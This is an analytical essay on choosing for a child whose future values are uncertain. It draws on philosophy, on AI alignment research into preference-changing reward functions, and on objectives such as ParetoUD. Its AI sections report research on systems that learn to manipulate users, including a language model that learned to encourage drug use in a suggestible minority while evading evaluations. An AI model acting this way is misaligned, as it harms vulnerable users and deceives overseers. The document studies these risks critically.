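The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had described a similar problem three decades earlier. *Opting* compares decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Her "big" decisions have four features: they transform a person's beliefs and desires, they are practically impossible to reverse, the person knows both of these things, and she continues to measure her life against the option she turned down. We normally call a choice rational if it serves the chooser's desires, given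 her beliefs. A big decision changes both, so it also changes the basis for calling a choice rational.

A note in Ullmann-Margalit's later version, *Big Decisions* (2006), describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring after having them. He finally had a child, became boring too, and was happy. Did he choose rightly? She answers with more questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

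Some people firmly favor the earlier self's judgment. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and to lose his ideals when he does. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. One can admire him and still doubt that a man of sixty must live by what he believed at twenty, since he may have learned something since then.

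Unlike the Russian, who has convictions to defend, a small child hardly has an earlier judgment that others could consult. Fekete asks what authority a toddler would have to say what makes an adult life good. A toddler can see that adults work and raise families, but more information would not help him decide whether those things are worth doing, because he lacks the capacities and experience to make sense of it. Even a ten-year-old, who is much further along, has little basis for judging a life spent in orchestras.

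Ullmann-Margalit suggests breaking a big decision into small, reversible steps. A couple can live together before they marry, and a professor can teach abroad for a term before moving there. The girl could try the violin for a term. This seems sensible, though the trial isn't a neutral test, because the lessons and praise may be what make her like it. *Opting* also describes people who drift, making small choices without noticing how much they add up to. An assistant that planned the girl's time a week at a time could lead the whole family to drift into making her a musician without anyone having decided on it. Small steps help only if someone occasionally checks where they are leading and is willing to turn back.

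### Weighing one self against another

In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Krister Bykvist (2006) considers someone who will wish she were single if she marries, and will wish she were married if she stays single. Her later self can't settle which life is better, because whichever life she chooses, she will prefer the other. Bykvist concludes that how she feels about a life matters only while she is leading it. So she should compare how she would feel about being married if she married with how she would feel about being single if she stayed single.

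A thought experiment in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) makes this comparison look natural. One pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and you then get the sorbet. Another makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and you then get the chocolate. The first outcome is obviously better, even though only the first pill leaves you wishing you had the other dessert.

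Under Bykvist's rule, the girl's parents would compare the violinist's feelings about her life with the footballer's feelings about hers. Neither woman would have to judge a life she doesn't know. However, the rule also favours whichever plan produces the more easily satisfied adult, so it would rank raising a daughter who was delighted by everything above any other plan.

Pettigrew gives the present self a say as well. He treats a person as a group of selves at different times, each with its own values, and thinks the self who is choosing must act for the whole group. Every self assigns a utility to a possible life, and the chooser takes a weighted average:

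$$U(o) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,U_i(o), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Here o is one possible course of life, U<sub>i</sub>(o) is the value that self i would place on it, and α<sub>i</sub> is the weight that the chooser gives to that self. Only the selves who would exist in that life count, so the police officer a woman might have become has no say about her life in another job.

In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri must choose between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. She would find police work frustrating now because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people tend to take on the values of their jobs, and she expects that after some years in the police she would value conformity more and like the work. Suppose all her selves give conservation work a 6, but her past and present selves give police work a 2 and the police officer she would become gives it an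 18. If w is the weight given to that later self, police work scores 2(1 − w) + 18w, or 2 + 16w.

| Weight of the later self | Police | Conservation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 6 | Conservation |
| 0.25 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 0.50 | 10 | 6 | Police |

The facts about Aneri are the same in every row, so the answer depends only on how much weight she gives each of her selves. Pettigrew lets her choose the weights within limits. He thinks she owes some weight to every self, unless she finds that self's values morally abhorrent, and may owe more to those who will bear most of the consequences. She may also give less weight to a self whose values are very unlike her own. This lets her prevent a fanatical future self from deciding the choice just by wanting something strongly enough.

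Paul objects that this treats a person's own future selves as if they were other people. That objection is weaker when parents are choosing for the girl, because she is a different person from them. Paul also objects that we may not be able to compare utilities across such different selves, and this applies just as much to the girl. Nobody has a common scale for measuring a violinist's love of music against a footballer's love of football.

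Pettigrew also admits that the method can give different answers depending on how finely the outcomes are described. In his example, a man is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, and his feelings about introverts and extroverts will shift as he learns which she is. Not adopting scores 1. Adopting scores 2 if he lists the outcome simply as "I become Sophie's parent", but 0 if he splits it according to her temperament and how his views would develop. Pettigrew replies that one level of description must be correct, but a programmer would still have to work out which.

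The ten-year-old poses a more basic difficulty because, unlike Aneri, she does not set her own weights. Her present self has only vague views about either life, and her later self will live with the results for perhaps sixty years, which seems a good reason to give the later self nearly all the weight. But then the formula becomes almost the same as Bykvist's rule and favors the plan that produces the most enthusiastic adult. If her parents want to avoid that, they have to choose a lower weight for the later self, and the girl can't tell them what it should be. A developer who built the method into a planning assistant would make this choice for every family that used it.

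### Approval after the fact

"I'll be glad I did it" is often a good reason to do something, such as going for a run, but Harman showed that it can also be a bad reason. Pettigrew describes a similar case, in which Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but if she waits three months, there is no risk. She knows that if she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and would not exchange that child for any other. She should obviously wait, even though she will be glad if she doesn't.

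The political philosopher Matthew Clayton nevertheless gives the grown child's point of view a central place. In *Independence for Children*, he argues that parents owe young children an upbringing guided by ideals and reasons that the children can later accept in the light of whatever religious or ethical values they go on to hold. He infers that parents should introduce children to competing views of the good life but have no right to steer them towards one. In *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing* (2013), he says that parents act illegitimately if they enrol a child in controversial religious practices.

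Clayton must mean this demand to require that parents act on reasons their child could accept whichever reasonable values she came to hold, since he denies that parents may steer their children at all. The demand would be far too weak if it concerned only the values she ends up with. Suppose devout parents raise two sisters in the same way, and one keeps the faith while the other leaves. The parents would have treated one daughter legitimately and wronged the other by the same conduct, and they could have avoided wronging either by indoctrinating both more thoroughly.

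The stronger demand gives the ten-year-old's parents some guidance. They could defend choosing the music school to either woman if they chose it because it teaches well and the pupils are kind to each other. But if they chose it because a life without music is a lesser life, the footballer could reject their reason. So whether the plan is acceptable may depend on why they chose it.

Anti-perfectionism is the view that people with power over others should not act on contested ideas of how to live. *Perfectionism for children, anti-perfectionism for adults* examines four leading arguments for this view and argues that all four depend on the people affected being adults and fail for children. This is a serious challenge, because a state that imposes a religion on an adult overrides convictions he already has, while a baby has none to override. Clayton can answer that the baby will become an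 adult who has to live with what her parents did. But he then needs to explain why she could object to how they shaped her if she is now happy with the result.

Her happiness is poor evidence, because successful conditioning would make her approve of it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster described a related problem, which he called adaptive preference. People stop wanting what they cannot have, without noticing, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster used this idea against utilitarians, asking why a society should get credit for satisfying wants that had shrunk to fit what it offered. He distinguished adaptive preference from deliberately training oneself to want other things and from manipulation by someone else.

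A girl who grows up where nobody plays an instrument and decides that music is dull may be like the fox. The girl at the music school is different, because she came to love something she had plenty of. But her parents still can't treat her satisfaction as independent evidence for their choice, because each woman's upbringing produced the standard by which she now judges it. Elster thought a preference was less suspect if the person was free to do otherwise, so if the violinist had a real chance to give up music at eighteen and kept playing, that would count for something, though not very much after eight years of practice.

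### Can the test be repaired?

One obvious fix is to count only the approval a person would give with full information. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed something like this for "nudges", which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. Their test is whether people would judge themselves better off afterwards if they had all the evidence and reasoned without mistakes.

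In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses an objection raised by Paul and Sunstein, in which the government nudges a man who prefers to remain childless into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge. He isn't misinformed, so more information would not change his mind. Full information would help in other cases, such as when the violinist thanks her parents because she believes no other school was in reach. If she then learns that their assistant left several off the list, she may take her thanks back.

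Another repair requires the person to favor the choice both before and after making it, but Pettigrew shows that even this is not enough. Suppose a man rates parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120. If he adopts, he will become gloomier about everything and rate parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He prefers being a parent at both times, yet he would be much better off childless, because he would keep rating his life at 120. Pettigrew therefore applies the test to weighted averages of the present and future ratings. With three quarters of the weight on the present self, adopting scores 99 and remaining childless scores 120, so a nudge toward adopting fails the test.

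The same method has a less welcome result for the man who was happy to be childless. Pettigrew supposes that he gives parenthood 8 and childlessness 12 now, but would give parenthood 128 once he had a child. With the same weights, adopting a child scores 38 and staying childless scores 12, so the government may nudge him to adopt. Giving the later self any more than a thirtieth of the weight would be enough for this result. Pettigrew accepts it, although he had earlier used the case to show that Thaler and Sunstein's test was too permissive. If a large enough change in someone's values can justify causing that change, the method has not fully escaped the original problem. It also can't do much for a small child, who hasn't formed views about the options or settled how much her later selves should count.

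Perhaps a person's approval should count only if it would survive learning how it came about. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin held that people can be autonomous without having chosen all their own ends, as long as they endorse, on reflection, both those ends and how they acquired them. Pettigrew thinks the adoptive father could pass this test too, because he knows the government nudged him and still wants to be a father. Pettigrew concludes that the wrong in shaping people's unsettled ends is an abuse of power rather than a loss of autonomy, whether by the government or by any "actor with very significant power over my life". A company whose assistant plans the childhoods of millions seems to have that kind of power.

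This may give up on the test too quickly, because someone can approve of a result without approving of how it came about. A woman may love the violin, find out that an assistant recommended it because its maker sold violin lessons, and object to having been treated that way, even though she would not want to be anyone else. Her complaint deserves to be taken seriously because she has nothing to gain from it. The test works badly for someone whose upbringing left her unable to question it, since she will approve of anything. So the test needs a separate requirement that she can think critically about her upbringing.

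The last repair is to consult several of the adults the child might have become. Suppose the violinist would give the music plan 9 out of 10 and the local plan 4, while the footballer would do the reverse. Neither plan passes if it needs at least 5 from both women, but both pass if the minimum is 3. A plan under which the girl never learned to read might get 1 from each woman and fail at either threshold. Asking both women is better than asking one, because no plan can pass just by producing an adult who likes it. But this method mostly rules out bad upbringings and doesn't choose between decent ones.

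It also requires someone to decide which possible adults count. If the parents had handed the girl over to a cult, she might have grown up to reject every ordinary school, and it would be absurd to let that woman veto both plans. But leaving her out means judging in advance which upbringings are acceptable. The women also can't judge each other's lives very well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses cochlear implants, which deaf children who get them usually receive before the age of three. Someone who grew up in a deaf community can't say from her own experience what a hearing childhood would have been worth to her, and a person who grew up hearing has the same difficulty judging a deaf childhood.

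### What the child does herself

Most of these tests treat the girl as passive in acquiring her values. But Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often acquire values by working at it. Someone who wants to appreciate wine can't yet taste what experts taste, and has only what Callard calls an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp" of why the effort is worthwhile. She can still act rationally on that grasp, which gives her a proleptic reason, Callard's term for a reason she expects to understand better later.

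A ten-year-old can aspire in this sense. She may practise a slow movement because she wants to hear what her teacher hears in it and can't yet. Another girl may practise just as long because an app gives her points. Both may love music at eighteen and be grateful, but the first girl helped form that value in a way the second did not. Parents can also see this difference while the girls are practising, without waiting fifteen years to learn how their daughter judges the result.

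Aspiration is probably the most useful addition to retrospective endorsement, but it has limits. A child usually can't aspire to play the violin until someone introduces her to it, so adults still largely choose what she works towards. A three-year-old can hardly aspire to anything so distant. And a cult's most eager recruits aspire too, so a child's effort to acquire a value doesn't prove that the value is good.

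Effort also needs to leave room for refusal. Fekete argues that disagreements between a person's earlier and later judgments should stay open to reconsideration, and that nothing in the argument permits continuing an intervention that the person refuses. That rule is too strict for children, who may have to learn to read whether they like it or not. But if the girl asks at twelve, and again at thirteen, to stop playing the violin, her parents should not dismiss her request on the grounds that she will thank them at twenty-five.

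The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought upbringing differed from genetic design because a child can answer back. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he argued that people must be able to see themselves as authoring their own lives. An adolescent can argue with her parents about how they raised her, and can reject much of it. If they had chosen her genes to make her musical, she could still refuse to play, but she could not argue with the intention they had built into her body. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents may presume that the child would agree.

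He probably drew the line too sharply. Adults often can't undo what happened to them at three, and a girl with genes for musical talent can become a lawyer. But his question is still worth asking about an AI system that helps to raise a child. A sixteen-year-old can ask her father why he sent her to the music school, and then tell him he was wrong. If he sent her there because an assistant put it at the top of a list and nobody asked why, he has no reasons to give her, so she can't argue with anyone about the decision.

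## What does an AI system do when it is trained to satisfy preferences it can change?

Parents can weigh their daughter's present wishes against her later gratitude without a fixed rule, but the developers of an AI system usually need one because they train the system by scoring what it does. If the score depends on a person's preferences, and the system can change those preferences, then the developers' choice of score determines which version of the preferences counts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the consequences of the different choices in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, the founding formal analysis of the problem.

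### When the reward function can change

A Markov decision process is a standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step, the system observes the state of the world and takes an action, and the action affects which state is likely to come next. A fixed reward function scores each step, and the system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward.

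In the version that Carroll and colleagues introduced, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the person's reward function can change too. They write θ for her "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how she rates things, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>. The rule for what happens next then covers the person as well as the world:

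$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This is the probability that taking action a, when the world is in state s and the person is in state θ, leads to a particular new state of both. It works one step at a time, whereas the earlier formula for the ten-year-old's values covered eight years at once.

A girl may rate a violin lesson differently as a child than she would as an adult, so the same lesson can have several scores. If one policy is best under every reward function she could come to have, it doesn't matter which ratings the developers use. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. They assume that the system already knows all of these reward functions and how its actions would change them, so the difficulties they find are not due to ignorance.

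### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it leaves him alone, he goes back to normal. His ratings depend on which state he is in:

| | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

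Suppose the developers add up the ratings Bob gives at each step, which seems a natural way to measure his satisfaction. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob still hates conspiracy theories when he sees it. Each later one scores 100. Over H steps, showing him conspiracy theories throughout scores 100H − 200, and leaving him alone scores 10H. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps, by 20 to 0, but influencing him scores higher over three steps, by 100 to 30, and over a hundred steps, by 9,800 to 1,000.

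The system has an incentive to manipulate Bob even if nobody programs it to, because changing him is part of the best-scoring behaviour. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates this kind of incentive, an influence incentive, if every best-scoring policy makes the person's reward function develop differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to Bob's case, because the clicks they maximise include those users make after their preferences have changed.

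They also prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions, where the change is permanent and nothing is random. If the average rating per step after the change is higher than the best average available without it, influencing the person produces a higher total rating once the horizon is long enough. The later gains eventually outweigh the initial loss, because the person bears that loss only once.

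A system that serves a child may have many years in which to satisfy her preferences. Suppose the ten-year-old would rate football at 6 out of 10 every year, and the violin at 2 in the first year but 9 in each later year, once she had come to love it. These numbers are invented. Over two years, football would total 12 and the violin 11, but over eight years, football would total 48 and the violin 65. Plenty of parents would choose the violin for much the same reason. But a system that maximised this total would be just as ready to choose a game that its developer sold, if she could come to love that instead.

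According to Carroll and colleagues, the view that Bob's contentment as a conspiracy theorist is what counts depends on two disputed assumptions: that well-being adds up over time, and that ratings from different selves share a common scale. The view is close to Bykvist's rule that a person's attitude to a life matters only while she is leading it. Bob could not protect himself by exaggerating his ratings. Over a hundred steps, he would have to rate the first conspiracy theory below −8,900 to make inaction score higher, but his conspiracy theorist self could exaggerate in return, and neither self would have a reason to stop. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) also distinguishes satisfying a preference the system induced from the flourishing that comes with a commitment a person has thought about and can still revise.

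Shortening the horizon helps in Bob's case, and it stops a system from planning any change that takes longer than the horizon. But it can also make the system ignore harm that its influence causes later. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but later makes users distrust the site, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. Carroll and colleagues note that this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

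An AI system can learn to manipulate users even in short exchanges. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a temptation such as drug use, and some gave better ratings to replies that encouraged it. The model learned to give those users encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were open to such encouragement, the model learned to identify them from hints in their background and kept giving everyone else proper advice. Tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change.

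Other language models played the users, so we can't infer from the experiment how often real people would reward such replies. It does show that good average behaviour may hide harm to a minority of unusually suggestible users. Children could easily be in that minority, though none took part.

### Holding a person to earlier preferences

Developers could instead score everything by the preferences Bob had at the start, so that the system gains nothing by making him easier to please. If he is not yet a conspiracy theorist when they record his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to leave him alone. But if he already is one, the highest-scoring policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he loses interest, the system will draw him back in, because his new ratings don't count.

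This is value lock-in for a single person, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again every year may not prevent it, since he will probably give the same answer if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist.

Their appendix gives a more everyday example, based on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. A player cares about the score and enjoys delivering plates, but has no interest in onions. Delivering one onion would raise the weight she gives to onions from 0 to ½. A robot partner that maximised her initial preferences would have a reason to stop her from ever delivering an onion, even when doing so would improve the team's score, because she might start to care about onions. By the same logic, an assistant that served the ten-year-old's recorded preferences might score best by keeping her away from the school orchestra's open day.

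Lock-in can also be partial. Tomašev and colleagues model an assistant that keeps updating its picture of the user but always lags behind. At each step, the picture moves a fraction λ of the way towards her current values, and her values move a fraction α of the way back towards the picture. If we leave out the rest of their model and suppose that everything else in her life pushes her values along by u per step, they end up changing by

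$$v = \frac{u}{1 + \alpha/\lambda}$$

With λ at 0.1 and α at 0.05, she changes a third more slowly than she otherwise would. This proportional slowdown is the same at any age, but a child loses more because she has more changing to do. Tomašev and colleagues assume this backward pull rather than measure it, so the result is a warning about slow-learning assistants, not an estimate of how strongly real ones hold people back.

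Scoring an AI system by a person's initial preferences can also lead it to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. Becoming a poet would change his preferences, and he would hate it. The best policy by his initial preferences is still to push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would then rate every step at −10.

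Many childhood ambitions are like Derek's. A ten-year-old girl who wants to be a professional footballer has little idea what the training is like at sixteen. An assistant that treated her ambition as a fixed instruction could keep her training for years after she had come to dread it.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious fault in each.

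| Objective | What the system maximises | Why it seems attractive | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of the ratings the person gives at each step | The person living through a moment should judge it | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | The sum over all steps, as the person rates them at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores earlier selves, so influencing Bob pays even with one step |
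| Initial reward | The sum over all steps, as the person would have rated them at the start | Later changes in preference earn the system nothing | Locks Bob in, or pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The sum over all steps, each rated by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without the system | Leaves room for people to develop | Gives up on improving that development, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
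| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the development of preferences as it would have been | Rules out influence altogether | Rules out helpful influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's rating of the next step alone | A system that ignores the future can't plan to exploit it | Chooses clickbait, and is less capable |
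| Privileged reward | The sum over all steps, as rated by one reward function that someone has picked as correct | Some of a person's preferences may be better than others | Someone has to pick it, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | No single total; the policy must be at least as good as inaction for every reachable reward function, with no further gain possible for one unless another loses | No possible self ends up worse off | Often permits only inaction |

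Final reward scores a system on whether people approve in retrospect of what it did, so the system gains by influencing them to approve. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models is similar, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Privileged reward includes proposals to serve what people would want if they knew more and thought better, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition".

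A ninth formula might not solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised, she rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's case has the same numbers. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but the recommender to leave Bob alone, and a formula that uses only the numbers has to treat them alike. Developers could add information that distinguishes exercise from conspiracy theories, but they would be making the moral judgment themselves when they chose what to add.

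### Acting only when every possible self agrees

ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, comes closest to avoiding that judgment. It is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and its name combines "Pareto efficient" with "unambiguously desirable". A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

EU<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total reward when θ rates every step, and π<sub>noop</sub> is the policy of doing nothing. A reward function is reachable if the person could come to have it under some policy available to the system. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be made better under any reward function without being made worse under another.

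This resembles the earlier suggestion of asking several of the adults a child might become. It permits influence, so a tutor could teach a child to enjoy reading if all her possible selves were at least as well off by their own standards. But an objection from any one self rules a policy out. By the standards of Bob as he is now, each conspiracy theory is 110 points worse than being left alone, so any policy that includes even one is ruled out.

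The rule also tells the assistant to do nothing, or carry on as usual, in three of the other four examples that Carroll and colleagues work through. The exception is a man who drinks one glass of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. The rule lets the assistant frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and so drinks two. The rule can therefore forbid a nudge to exercise but allow a scare, because it compares totals and doesn't separately assess how the assistant influences the person.

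For a child, the set of reachable values is very large. Suppose each of the adults she might become had a 99% chance of accepting a plan, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would accept it is 37% for a hundred adults and less than 1% for five hundred. In practice their views would overlap a good deal, which makes unanimous acceptance more likely. But adding another possible adult can still only shrink the set of permitted plans, and if just one of them would think reading sinful, the assistant is not permitted to teach the girl to read.

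Under this definition, people who will never exist also get a veto. If an assistant could turn the girl into a fanatic, the fanatic's reward function counts as reachable, even if the assistant never would. A system with more influence may therefore do less. That may be a sensible limit on powerful systems, but it is an odd reason to refuse to teach a child to read. Leaving out the fanatic would raise the same difficulty as leaving out the woman raised in a cult.

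### What would have happened anyway

Several of these objectives compare the system's behaviour with an inaction baseline, which is how events and the person's values would have developed if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is hard to define. A recommender, for instance, has to show something, and in their clickbait example they count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

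The way a child's preferences would develop without an AI system is never neutral. Two nine-year-old boys might each get an AI tutor. Without it, one would spend his afternoons reading with his grandmother, and the other would spend them on a video app that had learned what keeps him watching. Constrained real-time reward would require the tutor to let both boys' preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. For the second boy, that means preserving the effects of another company's recommender. ParetoUD doesn't clearly help him, since the young man who would have grown up loving the app can veto the change to his preferences.

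The baseline also shifts as children come to depend on these systems. If a girl has talked to an assistant every day since she was five, switching it off when she is nine is itself an intervention, and may be painful.

The comparison with inaction can still help to show which changes a system caused, and so what its developer is responsible for. But it can't show whether those changes were bad for the child, because the people and products that would otherwise have shaped her may have been worse.

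### How much do people's answers move?

Carroll and colleagues assume that the reward functions are known. In practice, a system has to infer them from what people say and do, and people often give different answers to the same question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with a serious moral choice. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

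Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the features reordered and the patients sometimes on opposite sides, so that people would not remember them. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were spread over up to two weeks. On average, they went against their usual answer to a repeated comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the two patients were harder to choose between.

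Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether people weighed the features differently over time. They then split the participants at the median on the steadiness of their answers and of their models. 147 people were steady on both measures, 153 were unsteady on both, and the two mixed groups had 49 and 55. Because the splits were at the median, these figures don't measure what share of people are unsteady in absolute terms.

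The groups did differ in how well AI models could predict them. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the group that was unsteady on both measures than in the group that was steady on both. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers. Predictions for the unsteady group also tended to get worse as the training data aged.

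It is harder to say why people changed. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were working out what mattered most to them or because they were tired. An assistant should probably follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone aren't enough to distinguish the two. They suggest asking people for their reasons.

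The study's hypothetical choices, made by laypeople over two weeks, are poor evidence about how values change over a childhood, but its results are a reason for caution when inferring changes in values from behaviour. If a twelve-year-old picks the violin less often this month, she may have lost interest or just had a bad week. A system that treats every new answer as a new value will mistake noise for change, but averaging her answers may cause it to miss a real change of mind.

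### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran hold that AI systems can't avoid influencing people, so developers should govern that influence. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. It also separates what the system does from how its designers present it, such as how they frame options, which makes designers answerable for effects that the system's own choices did not cause.

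The system would aim at an estimate of the person's well-being, but only through policies that meet five constraints:

- Inner coherence: the system must not create too much conflict between the layers.
- Reflective endorsement: the person must not be too dissatisfied when she looks back at the end.
- Bounded influence: the system may move her preferences only so far from where they would otherwise have been.
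- Epistemic integrity: the system must not make her factual beliefs less accurate where they affect what she wants.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it should protect her ability to shape her own future.

Kanwal and Tran call these constraints "meta-preferences". They take the term from *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), where it means a person's preferences about her own preferences, such as the wish to be rid of a racist instinct. Most adults have some, but a small child has very few, so in her case the constraints would be the designers' views about how she should develop.

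Epistemic integrity seems the most useful of the five for children, because a system can avoid misleading a child without guessing what she will value. Kanwal and Tran report that in their earlier research, inaccurate folk theories shaped students' educational preferences, and correcting the theories changed those preferences. Inner coherence is more doubtful, because a fourteen-year-old torn between her parents' religion and her friends' politics may need to stay torn for a while, and a system that reduced the conflict might settle the matter too early. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, since a system can satisfy it by shaping the person who later gives the endorsement.

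That puts much of the weight on bounded influence, which works like a budget. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under a baseline policy, then limit both the total over time and the distance at each step:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \leq B, \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \leq \delta_{\max}$$

The budget depends heavily on the baseline. In the earlier toy calculation, the two schools left the girl's love of music 8.8 points apart at eighteen, so any budget smaller than that rules out whichever school is not the baseline. Kanwal and Tran see that the baseline has to vary, and suggest that in education the right baseline may be a human tutor. This is more sensible than comparing a tutor with nothing, but someone still has to choose which human tutor to compare against.

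The formula has two further problems. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit at each step to control how fast she changes, but it only caps how far she is from the baseline, so a system could move her the whole permitted distance in a single step. The formula also compares averages, so a policy with an even chance of making her adore music or despise it could look the same as one that left her mildly fond of it. Both problems seem fixable, the first by limiting the change between steps and the second by comparing the whole range of likely outcomes.

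Kanwal and Tran also criticise ParetoUD because it would probably recommend inaction in most real cases. That criticism is fair for children, though the rule does prefer an action to inaction when everyone's reward function favours it. Kanwal and Tran's own proposal, Constructive Alignment, permits more because it lets designers choose the tolerances, the baseline and the measure of distance. They acknowledge that these choices are moral as well as technical, but leave them unspecified. Constructive Alignment is therefore better understood as a list of decisions for developers than as a method they could apply now. Developers could more easily act on its suggestion that systems with more influence should meet stricter requirements. A daily companion for a seven-year-old would then face much stricter limits than an app that reminds her family about library books.

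Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target for general-purpose assistants. They argue that better information can't settle which values to serve when the values themselves change. They propose that developers instead align a system with the standards of its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. For a child, the role might be tutor. People already expect a good music teacher to try to make her pupils love music, and they would object if she made them afraid to quit. The difference between the two doesn't depend on which pupils become musicians. People would still have to agree on how far it applies to an AI tutor that is available all day and teaches millions of children at once.

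## Can a system keep a person's options open without knowing what they will want?

The objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared all score a system by somebody's preferences, so someone has to decide whose preferences count, and from what time. Some researchers have tried to leave preferences out of the score. They reward an assistant for expanding what a person can reach, and let her choose where to go. If boxes block a hallway, for example, a robot can clear a path without knowing which room she wants. This approach is appealing when the person is a ten-year-old, because nobody would have to predict what sort of woman she will become.

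### Choosing a menu before choosing a dish

Economists have modelled this idea. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who first choose a set of options and later choose one thing from it, as when they pick a restaurant and then a dish. A diner who knows she will want fish needs only fish on the menu, but one who isn't sure may prefer a menu with both fish and steak to a menu with only one of them.

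Suppose that she never minds having more options, and that anything which adds nothing to a menu still adds nothing when the menu grows. Kreps proved that she then behaves as if she had a list of possible future tastes and valued each set by the best choice it would give her under each taste. In the usual notation:

$$V(A) = \sum_s \pi_s \max_{x \in A} u_s(x)$$

Here A is the set, s is a possible taste, π<sub>s</sub> is its probability, and u<sub>s</sub>(x) is what option x would be worth to her if she had taste s.

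Suppose the ten-year-old will love either music or football at eighteen, and would rate two places like this:

| Her taste at eighteen | Music college | Football club |
|---|---|---|
| Loves music | 10 | 2 |
| Loves football | 1 | 8 |

If both tastes are equally likely, the music place alone is worth 5.5 and the football place alone is worth 5. Having both is worth 9, because she can take whichever she turns out to prefer. Keeping football open as well as music therefore adds 3.5, and this gain is also why it can be better to delay a decision.

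Some extra options add little or nothing. An accountancy course that she would rate at 1 with either taste adds nothing, because she would never take it. A second music college that a music lover would rate at 10.2 adds only 0.1.

Parents could use this formula without knowing what their daughter will want, but they would have to list what she might want and say how likely each taste is. If they thought she had a 90% chance of loving music, the music place alone would be worth 9.1 and both places 9.8, so keeping football open would add only 0.7. They could not learn the probabilities by watching her choose between sets, because doubling the probability of a taste and halving all the ratings that go with it leaves every V the same.

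### Measuring what a person can reach

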